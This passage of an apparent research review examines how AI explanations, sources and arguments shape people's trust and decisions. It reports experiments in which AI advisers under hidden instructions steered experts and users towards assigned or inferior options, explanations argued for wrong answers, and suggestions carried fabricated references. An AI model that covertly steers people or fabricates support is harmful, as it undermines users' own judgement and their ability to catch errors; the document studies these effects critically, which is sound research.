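| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Compared with bare answers, explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers almost back to the level for bare answers.

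Participants' ratings help to explain this. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justification 5.52 on average when an explanation supported a right answer and 5.51 when it supported a wrong one. Without explanations or sources, they wanted to ask a follow-up question for 71% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. With an explanation, both figures fell to about 28%. Both results fit the idea that a fluent explanation makes people think an error is less likely, whether or not the answer is right.

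Whether sources or explanations lead to more correct decisions depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, where it was right half the time, participants averaged about 53% correct with sources alone and 48% with explanations alone. If people responded in the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, the figures would be about 69% and 72%. The two designs would perform equally well if the AI were right about 75% of the time. These are rough projections, since real users would probably adjust to a better AI. But they show how a company could add explanations and measure an improvement in its users' decisions, even as those users became worse at catching the AI's errors.

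Sources helped, but participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the tasks that offered one, and 189 of the 308 never did. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

*Show me the evidence*, the fact-checking study, argues that because so few people clicked the links, the benefit may have come more from the reputation of the linked sites than from what the pages said. That could explain why people agreed more with right answers, but it is harder to see how reputation alone would make them agree less with wrong ones.

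### Keeping the evidence close

If the effort of checking matters, people should use evidence more when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on factual claims and could open two evidence documents, with the source names removed, in the same window. Participants named the evidence as most useful whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they saw an explanation. They used it less often when they had a written explanation, but turned to it when that explanation seemed weak or flawed.

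*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that explanations in this experiment did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. This differs from what Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found, possibly because the evidence was close at hand. The tasks also differed in other ways. Participants in the fact-checking study chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, which may have made caution seem more acceptable, and they all saw how certain the AI was.

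*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations with source material more directly. Participants checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third had a language model's explanation of that answer.

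Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as people with the full article. People with explanations accepted more answers and missed more errors. The prompt instructed the model to justify whatever answer it received, so it often generated arguments for wrong answers, although it sometimes generated objections instead. A writing assistant does much the same thing when it produces a rewrite first and a reason for it afterwards.

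Irons and colleagues suggest that for complex answers, such as an article's main finding, the full text may support better judgements than a few extracted paragraphs. Extracts can leave out a sentence that changes what they mean.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) compares two ways of showing people how a chatbot reached its claims about a dataset. Some claims came with citations that opened a window showing the steps of the analysis and their results, while others came with the program code behind the analysis or with no explanation. Compared with no explanation, citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. Incorrect claims also seemed less accurate with citations than with code, presumably because the code was harder to follow.

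### Errors that show

An explanation can also accidentally expose an error by contradicting itself. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues used to support wrong answers did this. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

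A reader can notice the contradiction without knowing the answer, as with the wall in the maze. But the researchers had not planted the contradictions, and the comparison rests on only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Many people also missed or ignored the contradictions.

Contradictions may become a less useful warning as models improve. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) study what they call error verifiability, or how well a justification lets a reader judge whether an answer is right. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader would have judged it correctly without the justification. They then measure the share of each group that readers judge correctly with the justification, and average the four shares. A reader who accepts every answer scores 1 in both groups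 of right answers and 0 in both groups of wrong ones, so their overall score is 0.5, the same as guessing, however accurate the AI is.

Zhu and colleagues mostly used language models as judges in place of human readers. The more accurate of the seven models they tested tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to detect. Training on preferences between responses could have a similar effect. Before this training, one small model's justifications helped the judges catch 72% of the wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that a reader would otherwise have missed. The share fell to 60% after the training.

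Information from outside the original justification helped, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem or the results of an external fact-check. Rewording the justifications or adding statements of confidence did not reliably help. The benefit of outside information matches the findings on sources, although the evidence about people is limited. In one test, 19 undergraduates judged answers to mathematics problems correctly 84% of the time without a justification and 81% with one.

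### A question of style

In the experiment closest to writing, people judged style. Bao, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Author?*, showed 95 people a short "mystery post" and writing samples from two authors, one of whom had written the post. All three texts were about the same topic, so participants had to rely on features such as sentence structure, punctuation and word choice. They chose an author, saw the AI's choice, and could then change their answer. The AI was wrong in five of the ten trials.

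One group saw only the AI's choice. A second also saw a rationale describing stylistic similarities and differences. A third saw two rewrites of the mystery post, one in each author's style, on the assumption that the real author's version would need fewer changes. The fourth saw both the rationale and the rewrites.

| What participants saw | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong |
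|---|---|---|
| AI's choice only | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| With a rationale | 14.2% | 49.2% |
| With rewrites | 12.5% | 54.2% |
| With both | 15.7% | 32.2% |

No type of explanation improved overall accuracy. All groups became more confident after seeing the AI's choice, whether it was right or wrong, and confidence rose most in the two groups that saw a rationale. The group with both explanations was the most willing to accept good advice, but it also gave in to bad advice most often. Its members also reported the largest drop in mental burden and time pressure.

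The groups had only about 24 people each, so the smaller differences in the table may mean little. The measure also has a problem. Bao and colleagues' formula divides by all the trials in which the AI was right, or all those in which it was wrong, so a group that happened to start with more right answers would have more of them to keep. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe a version that avoids this by counting only the cases in which one of the two, the person or the AI, was right at first and the other was wrong.

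The rewrites may have done better than the rationale because they gave people something to compare for themselves. But examples are not always safer than stated reasons. Casolin and colleagues tested explanations that highlighted important features, gave examples, or did both on 274 people. None was better than advice without an explanation. The two that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand. In an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023), however, examples helped people override wrong advice, while highlighted features increased over-reliance. The format of an explanation is evidently a poor guide to its effect, and it probably matters more whether people can use the explanation to test the answer.

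### What a writer can check

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues warn that their findings may not generalise to writing. Still, a writing assistant's reasons often include factual claims, and the evidence applies fairly directly to those claims. If the tool changes a date because "the treaty was signed in 1951", or adds a citation to support a sentence, the writer can look it up. A link to the relevant passage makes checking easier, but only if the passage supports the claim. Even an easy check doesn't help people who don't suspect an error, which may be why the lawyers cited invented cases.

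Writers can verify some reasons about language just as easily, such as that a sentence uses "important" twice. Nothing on the page confirms that a new version "flows better" or that "apply for leave" is more polite. Bao and colleagues make a similar point about authorship, where people have to weigh stylistic evidence that is hard to verify. Their task had a right answer, unlike the choice between two versions of an email.

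On the cost-benefit account, an explanation that the writer cannot check does not make a suggestion easier to verify. It can still make the writer think the suggestion is less likely to be bad, whether the suggestion is sound or flawed. This inference from other tasks suggests that explanations about tone and flow are the most likely to increase acceptance without improving judgement.

Such a rationale can still be useful when it shows the purpose of a change. If the office worker wants to sound friendly and the note reads "more formal", she can reject the suggestion because it conflicts with her goal, without knowing whether the note is true. The note helps less if she wants to sound formal, because she then has to trust that the phrase will sound formal to her boss.

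The possible consequences of a mistake also matter. Vasconcelos and colleagues observe that people rarely choose an automatic reply for an important email to their boss, presumably because a mistake could have serious consequences. Participants in the maze study knew what each correct answer was worth, but a writer often has to guess how much an error would matter, and may never find out that a sentence gave the wrong impression. The office worker could ask a colleague about "apply for leave" or look for real emails that use it, but either would probably take longer than rewriting the sentence.

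## Explanations as arguments: how reasons given by AI change people's judgements

An explanation can reassure people that a suggestion is sound without giving them any way to check it. Its content can also persuade them. Suppose an AI writing tool suggests "apply for leave" to an office worker, with a note that personnel departments use the phrase on their own forms. She now has a reason to use it, and if a colleague later asks about her wording, she may give that reason as her own.

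The most useful evidence on how an AI's reasons change people's judgements comes from studies that were not about writing. An experiment on news headlines separated the effect of an AI's reasons from the effect of its verdict. A trial with professional data analysts, whose work ended with a written report, tested recommendations and reasons together.

### Reasons to believe a false headline

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, asked about 1,200 Americans to judge 20 statements each. Roughly half judged news headlines and the rest trivia. Participants rated each statement from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. Some saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a sentence or two of explanation. About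 half of the verdicts were wrong.

GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it a headline and had it complete "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", regardless of whether the headline was true. They called the explanations for wrong verdicts deceptive, but a model's mistake would look much the same to a reader. They also kept only the more relevant and less repetitive explanations, so participants saw better arguments than the model usually produced.

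The table gives the estimated effects of wrong verdicts, in points on the five-point scale.

| | Belief in false statements | Belief in true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines, wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Headlines, further effect of an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |
| Trivia, wrong label alone | +1.19 | −2.57 |
| Trivia, further effect of an explanation | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.28 (not significant) |

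For headlines, adding an explanation increased the label's effect by a little under half. For trivia, explanations had no detectable added effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so don't need a reason to change their minds. The labels alone had also changed beliefs about trivia so much that explanations had less room to change them further.

The researchers did not preregister the trivia comparisons, meaning they had not committed to them before seeing the data. The materials may also contain a mistake. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as an example of a true trivia item, but flight recorders are bright orange, as the supposedly deceptive explanation stated. If the data contain the same error, the analysis counted some good advice as bad.

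The claim in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones, also comes from a comparison that was not preregistered. Deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.40 points more than honest ones for true headlines and 0.29 points more for false headlines. Danry and colleagues think that novelty and emotional content may be responsible. A simpler possibility is that many people's first ratings were roughly right. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point but down by three, so a deceptive explanation can change the rating more than an honest one can. The comparison therefore doesn't show that deceptive explanations are inherently more persuasive.

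### When the reason does not support the verdict

Danry and colleagues cite older psychology research which found that even poor reasons can change what people do. If any explanation would have had the same effect, its content would hardly matter. They could examine whether the content mattered because they had classified each explanation as logically valid or invalid. In a valid explanation, the stated reason, if true, would establish the verdict.

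One true headline reported that President Biden had visited US troops in Poland. The deceptive explanation stated that he had never visited troops there. This is false, but if it were true, the headline would be false. A false headline reported that Planned Parenthood, a provider of reproductive health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation was that the organisation was planning a nationwide bus tour. Even if it was, that wouldn't show that the event existed, so the explanation is invalid.

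Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after invalid explanations than after valid ones (p = 0.02). One sentence in the paper describes this as an increase, but the coefficient and the heading above that sentence indicate a decrease. The difference for true headlines was similar (0.31 points) but not statistically significant. If about half of the explanations for false headlines were invalid, then valid ones added roughly 0.5 points to the effect of the label and invalid ones about 0.15. That would mean people did respond to whether the reason supported the verdict.

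This evidence is weaker than it looks from the p-value. The study used only 28 headlines, each with one deceptive explanation. Valid and invalid explanations therefore belonged to different headlines, and people may have reacted to the headlines rather than to whether the explanations were valid. The analysis also treated all ratings as independent, although each person gave 20, which probably makes chance differences look more reliable than they are.

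Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot faulty logic. This could help with the bus tour example, where readers can see from the text that the reason doesn't support the verdict. It would not help with the claim about Poland, where the logic is sound but the fact is wrong, so readers would have to look it up. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking, which measures how well they resist tempting wrong answers, were not significantly less affected by deceptive explanations of headlines. People who said they knew more about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe the headline after reading a deceptive explanation of it.

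### An agent that argued for a side chosen by coin toss

Many choices in professional work, unlike whether a headline is true, have more than one reasonable answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The company, which develops the Claude models, published a randomised trial of this assumption in October 2026. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of what causes what, analyse a dataset with Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

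The data concerned a fictional farming cooperative whose board wanted to know whether to expand or end an advisory service for members. According to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), about 40% of members had signed up, and the board would support the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board did not say how to measure productivity, so the analysts had to make that choice and three others before they could produce an estimate. Each choice could change the estimate by several percentage points. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and the 凤凰网 report gives the share of analysts who followed the agent on each choice.

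| Decision | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or levels of productivity with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

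For each analyst and each decision, a virtual coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to present that option as its own view and make the strongest honest case for it. It was told not to lie, invent data or conceal unwelcome results, and it could change position if the evidence clearly went against it. The analysts did not know that they were working with an opinionated model whose opinions were set at random for each decision.

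Across the four decisions, analysts chose the option the agent argued for 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Herdagdelen and colleagues also report this as a difference of 72 percentage points. If analysts follow the agent 86% of the time whichever side it takes, 86% choose an option when the agent argues for it and 14% choose it when the agent argues against it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 60 to 83 points, so the effect is large even at the lower end.

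In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts changed their preference in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and 6% of the cases where it agreed. The 6% is a baseline for how often people changed their minds without an opposing argument. However, the cases are few, and analysts who state a preference early may differ from those who don't.

Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report. With only 50 analysts, though, the trial could have missed small or moderate differences.

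### The final recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence on the recommendation. When it argued for expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it argued against. Some chose a compromise, such as a one-year trial. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect of the agent's side at 17 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.069). A rough calculation from that p-value gives a plausible range of zero to about 35 points for the true effect. The agent's side also made analysts about 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this could also be due to chance (p = 0.110).

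By this stage, analysts' estimates largely determined their recommendations. An analyst who had estimated a gain of 6% would recommend expansion, while one who had estimated 1% would not. The agent had already influenced the choices that produced those estimates. In an exploratory analysis, the sides it had taken on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

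The same thing could happen in an essay. A writer who lets an assistant define the key term and choose the examples may reach the conclusion without further help, because few other conclusions fit that definition and those examples. A study that measured only whether the assistant's final paragraph was persuasive would miss most of the assistant's influence.

### Whose reasons they were

After the task, the analysts explained each of their choices without being able to reread the conversation. 77% of them repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, although they remembered most of their decisions accurately. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident as those who had departed from it at least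 once, averaging 71 and 73 respectively on a scale from 0 to 100.

The survey asked analysts why they had chosen one option over another, which they could answer honestly without saying where their reasons came from. People who learn a good argument from a colleague usually repeat it without mentioning the colleague. Some press coverage therefore went too far in concluding that the agent had planted ideas without the analysts noticing. Some of the arguments must also have been familiar to specialists, who could have given them unprompted, though this hardly explains the near-verbatim repetition.

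People also fail to report influences unrelated to AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes research in which estate agents saw listings with manipulated prices. The prices affected the agents' judgements as much as they affected students'. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

Still, the repetition matters to anyone who reads the finished report, because readers usually take an author's reasons as a sign that the author weighed the alternatives. Here, the author could sincerely give good reasons without ever having considered the other option. Turner draws the related conclusion that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The same caution applies to students who repeat the reason given for a suggested revision, and to writers who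 say they felt in control of a text.

### Was it a mistake to follow the agent?

Each option in these four decisions was defensible, so following the agent was not over-reliance. An analyst with no strong view has good reason to choose an option after hearing an honest argument for it, and rejecting the agent's advice would not have improved the report.

The analysts who used AI may even have done better work than another 11 who chose to do the task without it. 凤凰网 reports that, in a blind review, six of these 11 analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with three of the 50 produced with AI. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

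If the two groups were equally prone to serious flaws, a gap at least this large in that direction would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. But six out of 11 is an imprecise estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. More importantly, the analysts chose whether to use AI, and those who declined may have differed in skill, motivation or familiarity with the tools. The trial randomised which side the agent took, not who had an agent, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI prevented the flaws.

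In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science hiring assessment. Those who handed more of the work to the agent got further, but their solutions were more often invalid. Experts were more willing to finish less of the assessment so that they could break the task into parts and check the agent's output. This study also compares people who chose how to work, but the two findings are compatible. An agent may prevent many coding errors, and the people who rely on it most may still miss the errors that remain.

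A sound individual decision can also cause trouble when many people make the same one. In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a German account of the trial, Cornelißen (2026) reports that an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. Ten analysts who used it might submit matching reports, which a board could reasonably mistake for ten independent judgements.

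Cornelißen also lists several limits of the trial. It used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. Everyday agents are not usually told to argue for a side at each decision, so 86% may overstate what happens in ordinary use. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection that registration gives against choosing an analysis because its result is striking. Late registration is unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points, but it is another reason to give little weight to the results that fell just short of significance.

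An AI's influence is easier to criticise when one option is plainly better. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment that Sabour, Liu and colleagues published in *PNAS* in September 2026. The 233 participants considered financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, before and after a conversation with an AI adviser. Each decision had one best option and three inferior ones. Advisers with a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. Adding established influence tactics did not reliably increase the effect, and at least three-quarters of participants still called these advisers helpful. The decisions were hypothetical, so the results concern what people said they would choose.

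### Persuasion, indifference and saving effort

One analyst in the Anthropic trial spent more than 40 minutes on the background material and wrote a detailed plan before using the agent. The agent wrote the code but then argued against two of the plan's choices. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

That reply could mean at least three things. The analyst may have found the arguments convincing. They may have thought the two options were about equally good, so anyone's preference would have settled it. Or they may still have preferred the original plan, but not enough to keep defending it. Only the first is persuasion, since in the other two cases the analyst merely went along with the recommendation. Herdagdelen and colleagues do not claim to know which happened.

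Indifference probably explains part of the 86%. In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a side (this is separate from the 77% of analysts who repeated its arguments). In 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But indifference cannot easily explain why people who had stated a preference gave it up so much more often when the agent disagreed, unless those preferences were very weak.

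Most analysts probably did not accept the recommendations unread to save effort, since they remembered the arguments well enough to repeat them. This repetition is consistent with persuasion but does not prove it. An analyst could have read an argument without being convinced, accepted the recommendation because the code was already written, and recalled the argument later when asked for a reason in a survey.

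The experiment with news headlines is more informative about effort. When participants saw the AI's verdict, the slider for their new rating was already set to their old one, so those who moved it towards the AI's verdict weren't doing so to save effort. Explanations changed beliefs about headlines more than labels alone did, and for false headlines the valid explanations seem to have changed them most. This is reasonable evidence that the content of an explanation can change a judgement, at least for a few minutes and about news. It doesn't show how much of the analysts' agreement came from the agent's arguments.

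A further trial could separate the three possibilities. Some analysts could work with an agent that states a preference without giving reasons. If they followed it just as often, the arguments would have made little difference. Others could receive the best case for each option, which would leave indifferent people free to choose either. Raising the reward for a well-justified report would test whether people had been saving effort, as the larger bonus did in the maze study. Researchers could also give the analysts a similar problem a week later, without the agent. Those it had persuaded should make the same choice again and be able to defend it against the best argument for the other option.

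## Explained revisions and paraphrases: which ones writers accept

People who write in a second language often want to know the reason for a suggested sentence. Kim, Kim and colleagues interviewed 15 such writers in 2023. The writers first composed an email with their usual tools while thinking aloud. They chose from six situations, such as disputing a fine for bad recycling or asking a boss for a week off to attend a friend's wedding. Twelve used Grammarly, and seven used translators to get paraphrases, for example by putting the same Korean sentence through several of them. The researchers then asked the writers about their difficulties and the features they wanted.

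The writers wanted different things explained. One asked why a tool had changed a sentence at all, and another asked whether it had detected that the text was an email. A third wanted to know which contexts an expression suits and how it compares with others that have similar meanings. One had stopped using Wordtune because it offered many versions without indicating "which one is the winner". Four writers liked written explanations, and one said Grammarly's made them more careful the next time they used a similar expression.

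Kim, Kim and colleagues sketched four additions to a paraphrasing tool: a confidence score, example sentences, a chart of how common each version is, and a written explanation. They warned that the way a tool presents an explanation could influence the writer's decision and so bias the text, and that people writing in a second language might be especially vulnerable. They supported this warning with research on recommender systems, on software that advises doctors and on writing with an opinionated model, but did not test whether any of their four designs changed what people wrote.

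### Five aids beside four paraphrases

The group then built a tool and observed people using it. In *Design Opportunities for Explainable AI Paraphrasing Tools*, Kim, Le and colleagues (2025) report the final results for the tool whose right-hand pane stays empty until the writer clicks an aid. The participants were 22 Korean university students who rated their English as upper intermediate or lower. After practising with each aid, they had 20 minutes to write an academic email, such as a request to correct a grade, and could open any of the aids or none.

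| Aid | What it showed | Share of paraphrasing attempts in which people opened it | Average trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Each paraphrase in Korean | 63% | 3.82 |
| Score | A percentage and a bar | 48% | 3.36 |
| Written explanation | The tone of a paraphrase and where it would fit | 41% | 3.86 |
| Frequency | How often a chosen phrase occurs in published English | 9% | 4.14 |
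| Example sentences | Published sentences containing a chosen phrase | 7% | 4.41 |

The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write the explanations, prompting it to compare the paraphrase with the original in under 40 words. The prompt included both versions of the passage but not the rest of the email or its recipient. It also included six sample explanations, all describing situations where the paraphrase would be suitable. An explanation could still put a writer off by calling a sentence informal, but none of the samples advised keeping the original.

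Participants asked for paraphrases 258 times. They accepted a paraphrase in 67% of attempts where they opened at least one aid, and in 45% where they opened none. Acceptance was higher when they opened the score or the written explanation, but not when they opened the back-translation. Kim, Le and colleagues suggest that a translation helps people understand a paraphrase, while a score or an explanation helps them choose between several. A less favourable possibility is that writers treat a score or an explanation as a recommendation, whereas a translation leaves them to judge the paraphrase themselves.

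The figures can't show whether the aids persuaded writers to accept paraphrases, because participants chose when to open an aid. Some said they opened one to sort through options they were unsure about, but others wanted to confirm a choice they already had in mind. If people open an aid just before accepting a paraphrase, and close the window without opening one when all four paraphrases are poor, the aids will seem persuasive even if they change nothing.

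Language ability also complicates the comparison. Participants at the elementary level opened an aid in about 92% of their attempts, compared with 48% for those at the upper-intermediate level. If less proficient writers accept more paraphrases anyway, acceptance will be higher in attempts where an aid was opened, even if the aids have no effect. The statistical test also treated the 258 attempts as independent, although each participant contributed between 4 and 27 of them.

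The researchers planted no flawed paraphrases, so the acceptance rates don't show whether people chose well. They did ask native speakers to compare 112 of the chosen paraphrases with the original sentences. The native speakers found the paraphrase more natural in 65% of comparisons and more polite in 67%, and preferred the original in the rest. Participants had chosen only 12 of the 112 paraphrases without an aid, too few to show whether the aids improved their choices.

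Participants' own impressions are the most direct evidence of whether an explanation changed a choice. In the practice session, where they had one aid at a time, they rated their agreement that they would have chosen differently without it. Written explanations received the highest average rating, but it was only 3.2 out of 5, close to neutral. The average rating for the score was 2.6. People may also misjudge what they would have done otherwise.

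### More confidence, and less evidence for the original

Thirteen of the 22 participants said that having several aids made them more confident in their decisions. That confidence helps someone nervous about writing to a professor, but it doesn't show that the decisions were better. In Bao and colleagues' study of authorship, people became more confident after seeing the AI's choice, whether that choice was right or wrong.

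One participant doubted the score until the translation and written explanation seemed to make sense of it. But the explanation describes tone, which the score doesn't measure, so it gives no reason to believe a high score. Ten participants asked for more transparency about the scores.

The table also shows that participants trusted the example sentences most but opened them least. They rated the examples lowest for confidence in choosing a paraphrase, at 2.86 out of 5, compared with 3.91 for written explanations. To use the examples, a writer had to pick a phrase, type it in, read the results and decide whether they resembled the email. One participant preferred the written explanation because it took less thought. Five others turned to the examples when an explanation left them unsure, which suggests that examples can supplement an explanation if the writer has time for both.

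Less proficient participants relied more on the score. One elementary-level participant reasoned that the AI probably understood English better than they did. An upper-intermediate participant could not tell how the tool calculated the score and preferred their own judgement. This fits the 2023 warning about vulnerable writers, although it does not show that the score misled them.

The tool also offered aids, including percentage scores, for the four paraphrases but none for the writer's own sentence, which disappeared from the pop-up window. A writer whose first version was fine therefore saw nothing in favour of keeping it. Eleven participants asked for aids such as scores and translations for the original too, and one called the original a fifth option. The existing score could not have been used for the original, because sentences score higher partly for differing from it.

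### Eight suggestions, four of them flawed

In their September 2026 experiment with planted flaws, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec tested whether students choose better when they must write a reason for each decision. This requirement is a form of cognitive forcing. Here, "justification" means the student's written reason, as distinct from the rationale that comes with an AI suggestion.

The experiment was part of a university course. Each student spent about 12 minutes drafting a proposal for a data analysis, and the drafts averaged 359 words. Nearly half the students said they had used AI while drafting, mostly to improve the writing. A language model then produced eight suggestions for each draft, a sound one and a flawed one on each of four subjects: theory, data, analysis and writing. The researchers checked 152 of these suggestions by hand and found 147 were as intended. The other five were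 supposed to be sound but had problems.

All eight suggestions appeared at once, with a note that AI content can include mistakes. The researchers had randomly assigned students to one of three versions of the next step:

- 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately.
- 64 students did the same and wrote a brief justification for every decision.
- 62 students first chose between accepting all the suggestions, rejecting all of them or accepting some. Those who chose "some" were meant to pick the ones they wanted.

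The model then revised each draft using the accepted suggestions. In the version that offered a choice of all, none or some, a fault prevented students who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion. Tao and colleagues therefore used only the initial choice from that group.

| | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Students who accepted all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
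| Separate decisions | 81% | 65% | 31% |
| Separate decisions with justifications | 86% | 41% | 16% |
| All, none or some | Not usable | Not usable | 32% |

Students who wrote justifications accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and slightly more sound ones, though the second difference could be due to chance. Students averaged about 4.6 right decisions out of eight without justifications and 5.8 with them. Accepting every suggestion would have given four, so students who only had to click did little better than that.

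Tao and colleagues express the contrast as an interaction odds ratio of 0.180. The odds of accepting a suggestion are the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it. In their statistical model, the justification requirement multiplied the odds of accepting a flawed suggestion by 0.269, a cut of about 73%, and the odds of accepting a sound one by 1.491. The interaction odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, and it would have been 1 if the requirement had affected both kinds of suggestion alike. Students' acceptance rate for flawed suggestions fell by a little over a third, so the ratio does not mean that they became 18% as likely to accept them.

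Signal detection theory gives a similar result. When each group is treated as a single judge, sensitivity rises from about 0.5 without justifications to 1.3 with them. A hit here means rejecting a flawed suggestion, so a positive criterion means a tendency to accept. The criterion falls from 0.63 to 0.43, closer to neutral, so students also became somewhat less lenient, but they mainly got better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones.

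### The reasons students wrote

Even with the requirement, students accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions. Their justifications help explain why. The most common kind was vague approval, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", which would fit almost any suggestion. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people co-writing with AI, also found that writers' reasons for accepting text included its polish and the low effort of accepting it, neither of which involves much checking.

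Other students applied a rule of thumb. One accepted an invented theory because extra evidence is "always nice". Another thought a second source of data would make the results look more credible, though the data had nothing to do with the proposal. Such rules are sensible in general, but a writer still has to check the particular change, because more evidence strengthens a proposal only if it exists and is relevant.

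Some students repeated the benefits that the AI had claimed for its suggestions. This was clearest when it suggested reorganising the proposal in a way that did not suit the genre. In seven justifications for accepting that change, students repeated claims about better flow, readability or structure. The data analysts who worked with Anthropic's agent also repeated its arguments, but they had usually chosen between defensible options. The students were repeating an argument for a bad change, and they could meet the requirement to justify their decision by copying the AI's claim.

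A few students wrote more carefully about how a flawed suggestion related to their argument but still missed the flaw. Others rejected every flawed suggestion with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". They were right each time, but their justifications don't show whether they had found the flaws.

### Which flaws they noticed

The justification requirement reduced acceptance of all four flawed suggestions, but students recognised some flaws more readily than others. The table gives some of the reasons they wrote for rejecting each suggestion. A justification could contain more than one reason.

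| Flaw | What the AI suggested | Reasons for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | An invented or misused theory with made-up references | 24 said the theory contradicted the proposal or was irrelevant; 14 mentioned a factual error |
| Unsuitable data | A data source that did not fit the study | 20 said it was outside the topic or scope |
| Invalid inference | An illogical interpretation of the results | 22 identified faulty logic; 8 said the addition was unnecessary |
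| Wrong genre | A structure inappropriate for a proposal | 12 said the change was unnecessary; 9 referred to the conventions of the genre |

Most students who rejected the invalid inference saw the actual problem, which they could find by reading the suggestion, much as people in the maze study could see a path going through a wall. The invented theory was much harder to check because it looked like any other theory. To expose it, students had to search for the reference or already know the subject. One student did search and reported that they could not verify the theory and that the journal's name sounded made up.

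Of the 24 students who rejected the theory because it didn't fit, 18 gave no other reason. One asked why anyone would include evidence against their own argument. That student was right to reject the theory, but for a bad reason, since good academic writing often addresses opposing evidence. The same student might have accepted an invented theory that supported the proposal. Rejections like this count as successes in the acceptance rate, so the rate probably overstates how well students could detect fabrication.

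Tao and colleagues suspect that students who already know the literature are best able to catch a fabricated citation. A justification requirement prompts people to use what they know but doesn't give them new knowledge. If the researchers are right, the requirement could widen the gap between well-prepared students and the rest. They could not test this because the activity was anonymous and they had not measured students' prior knowledge.

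### What the experiment leaves open

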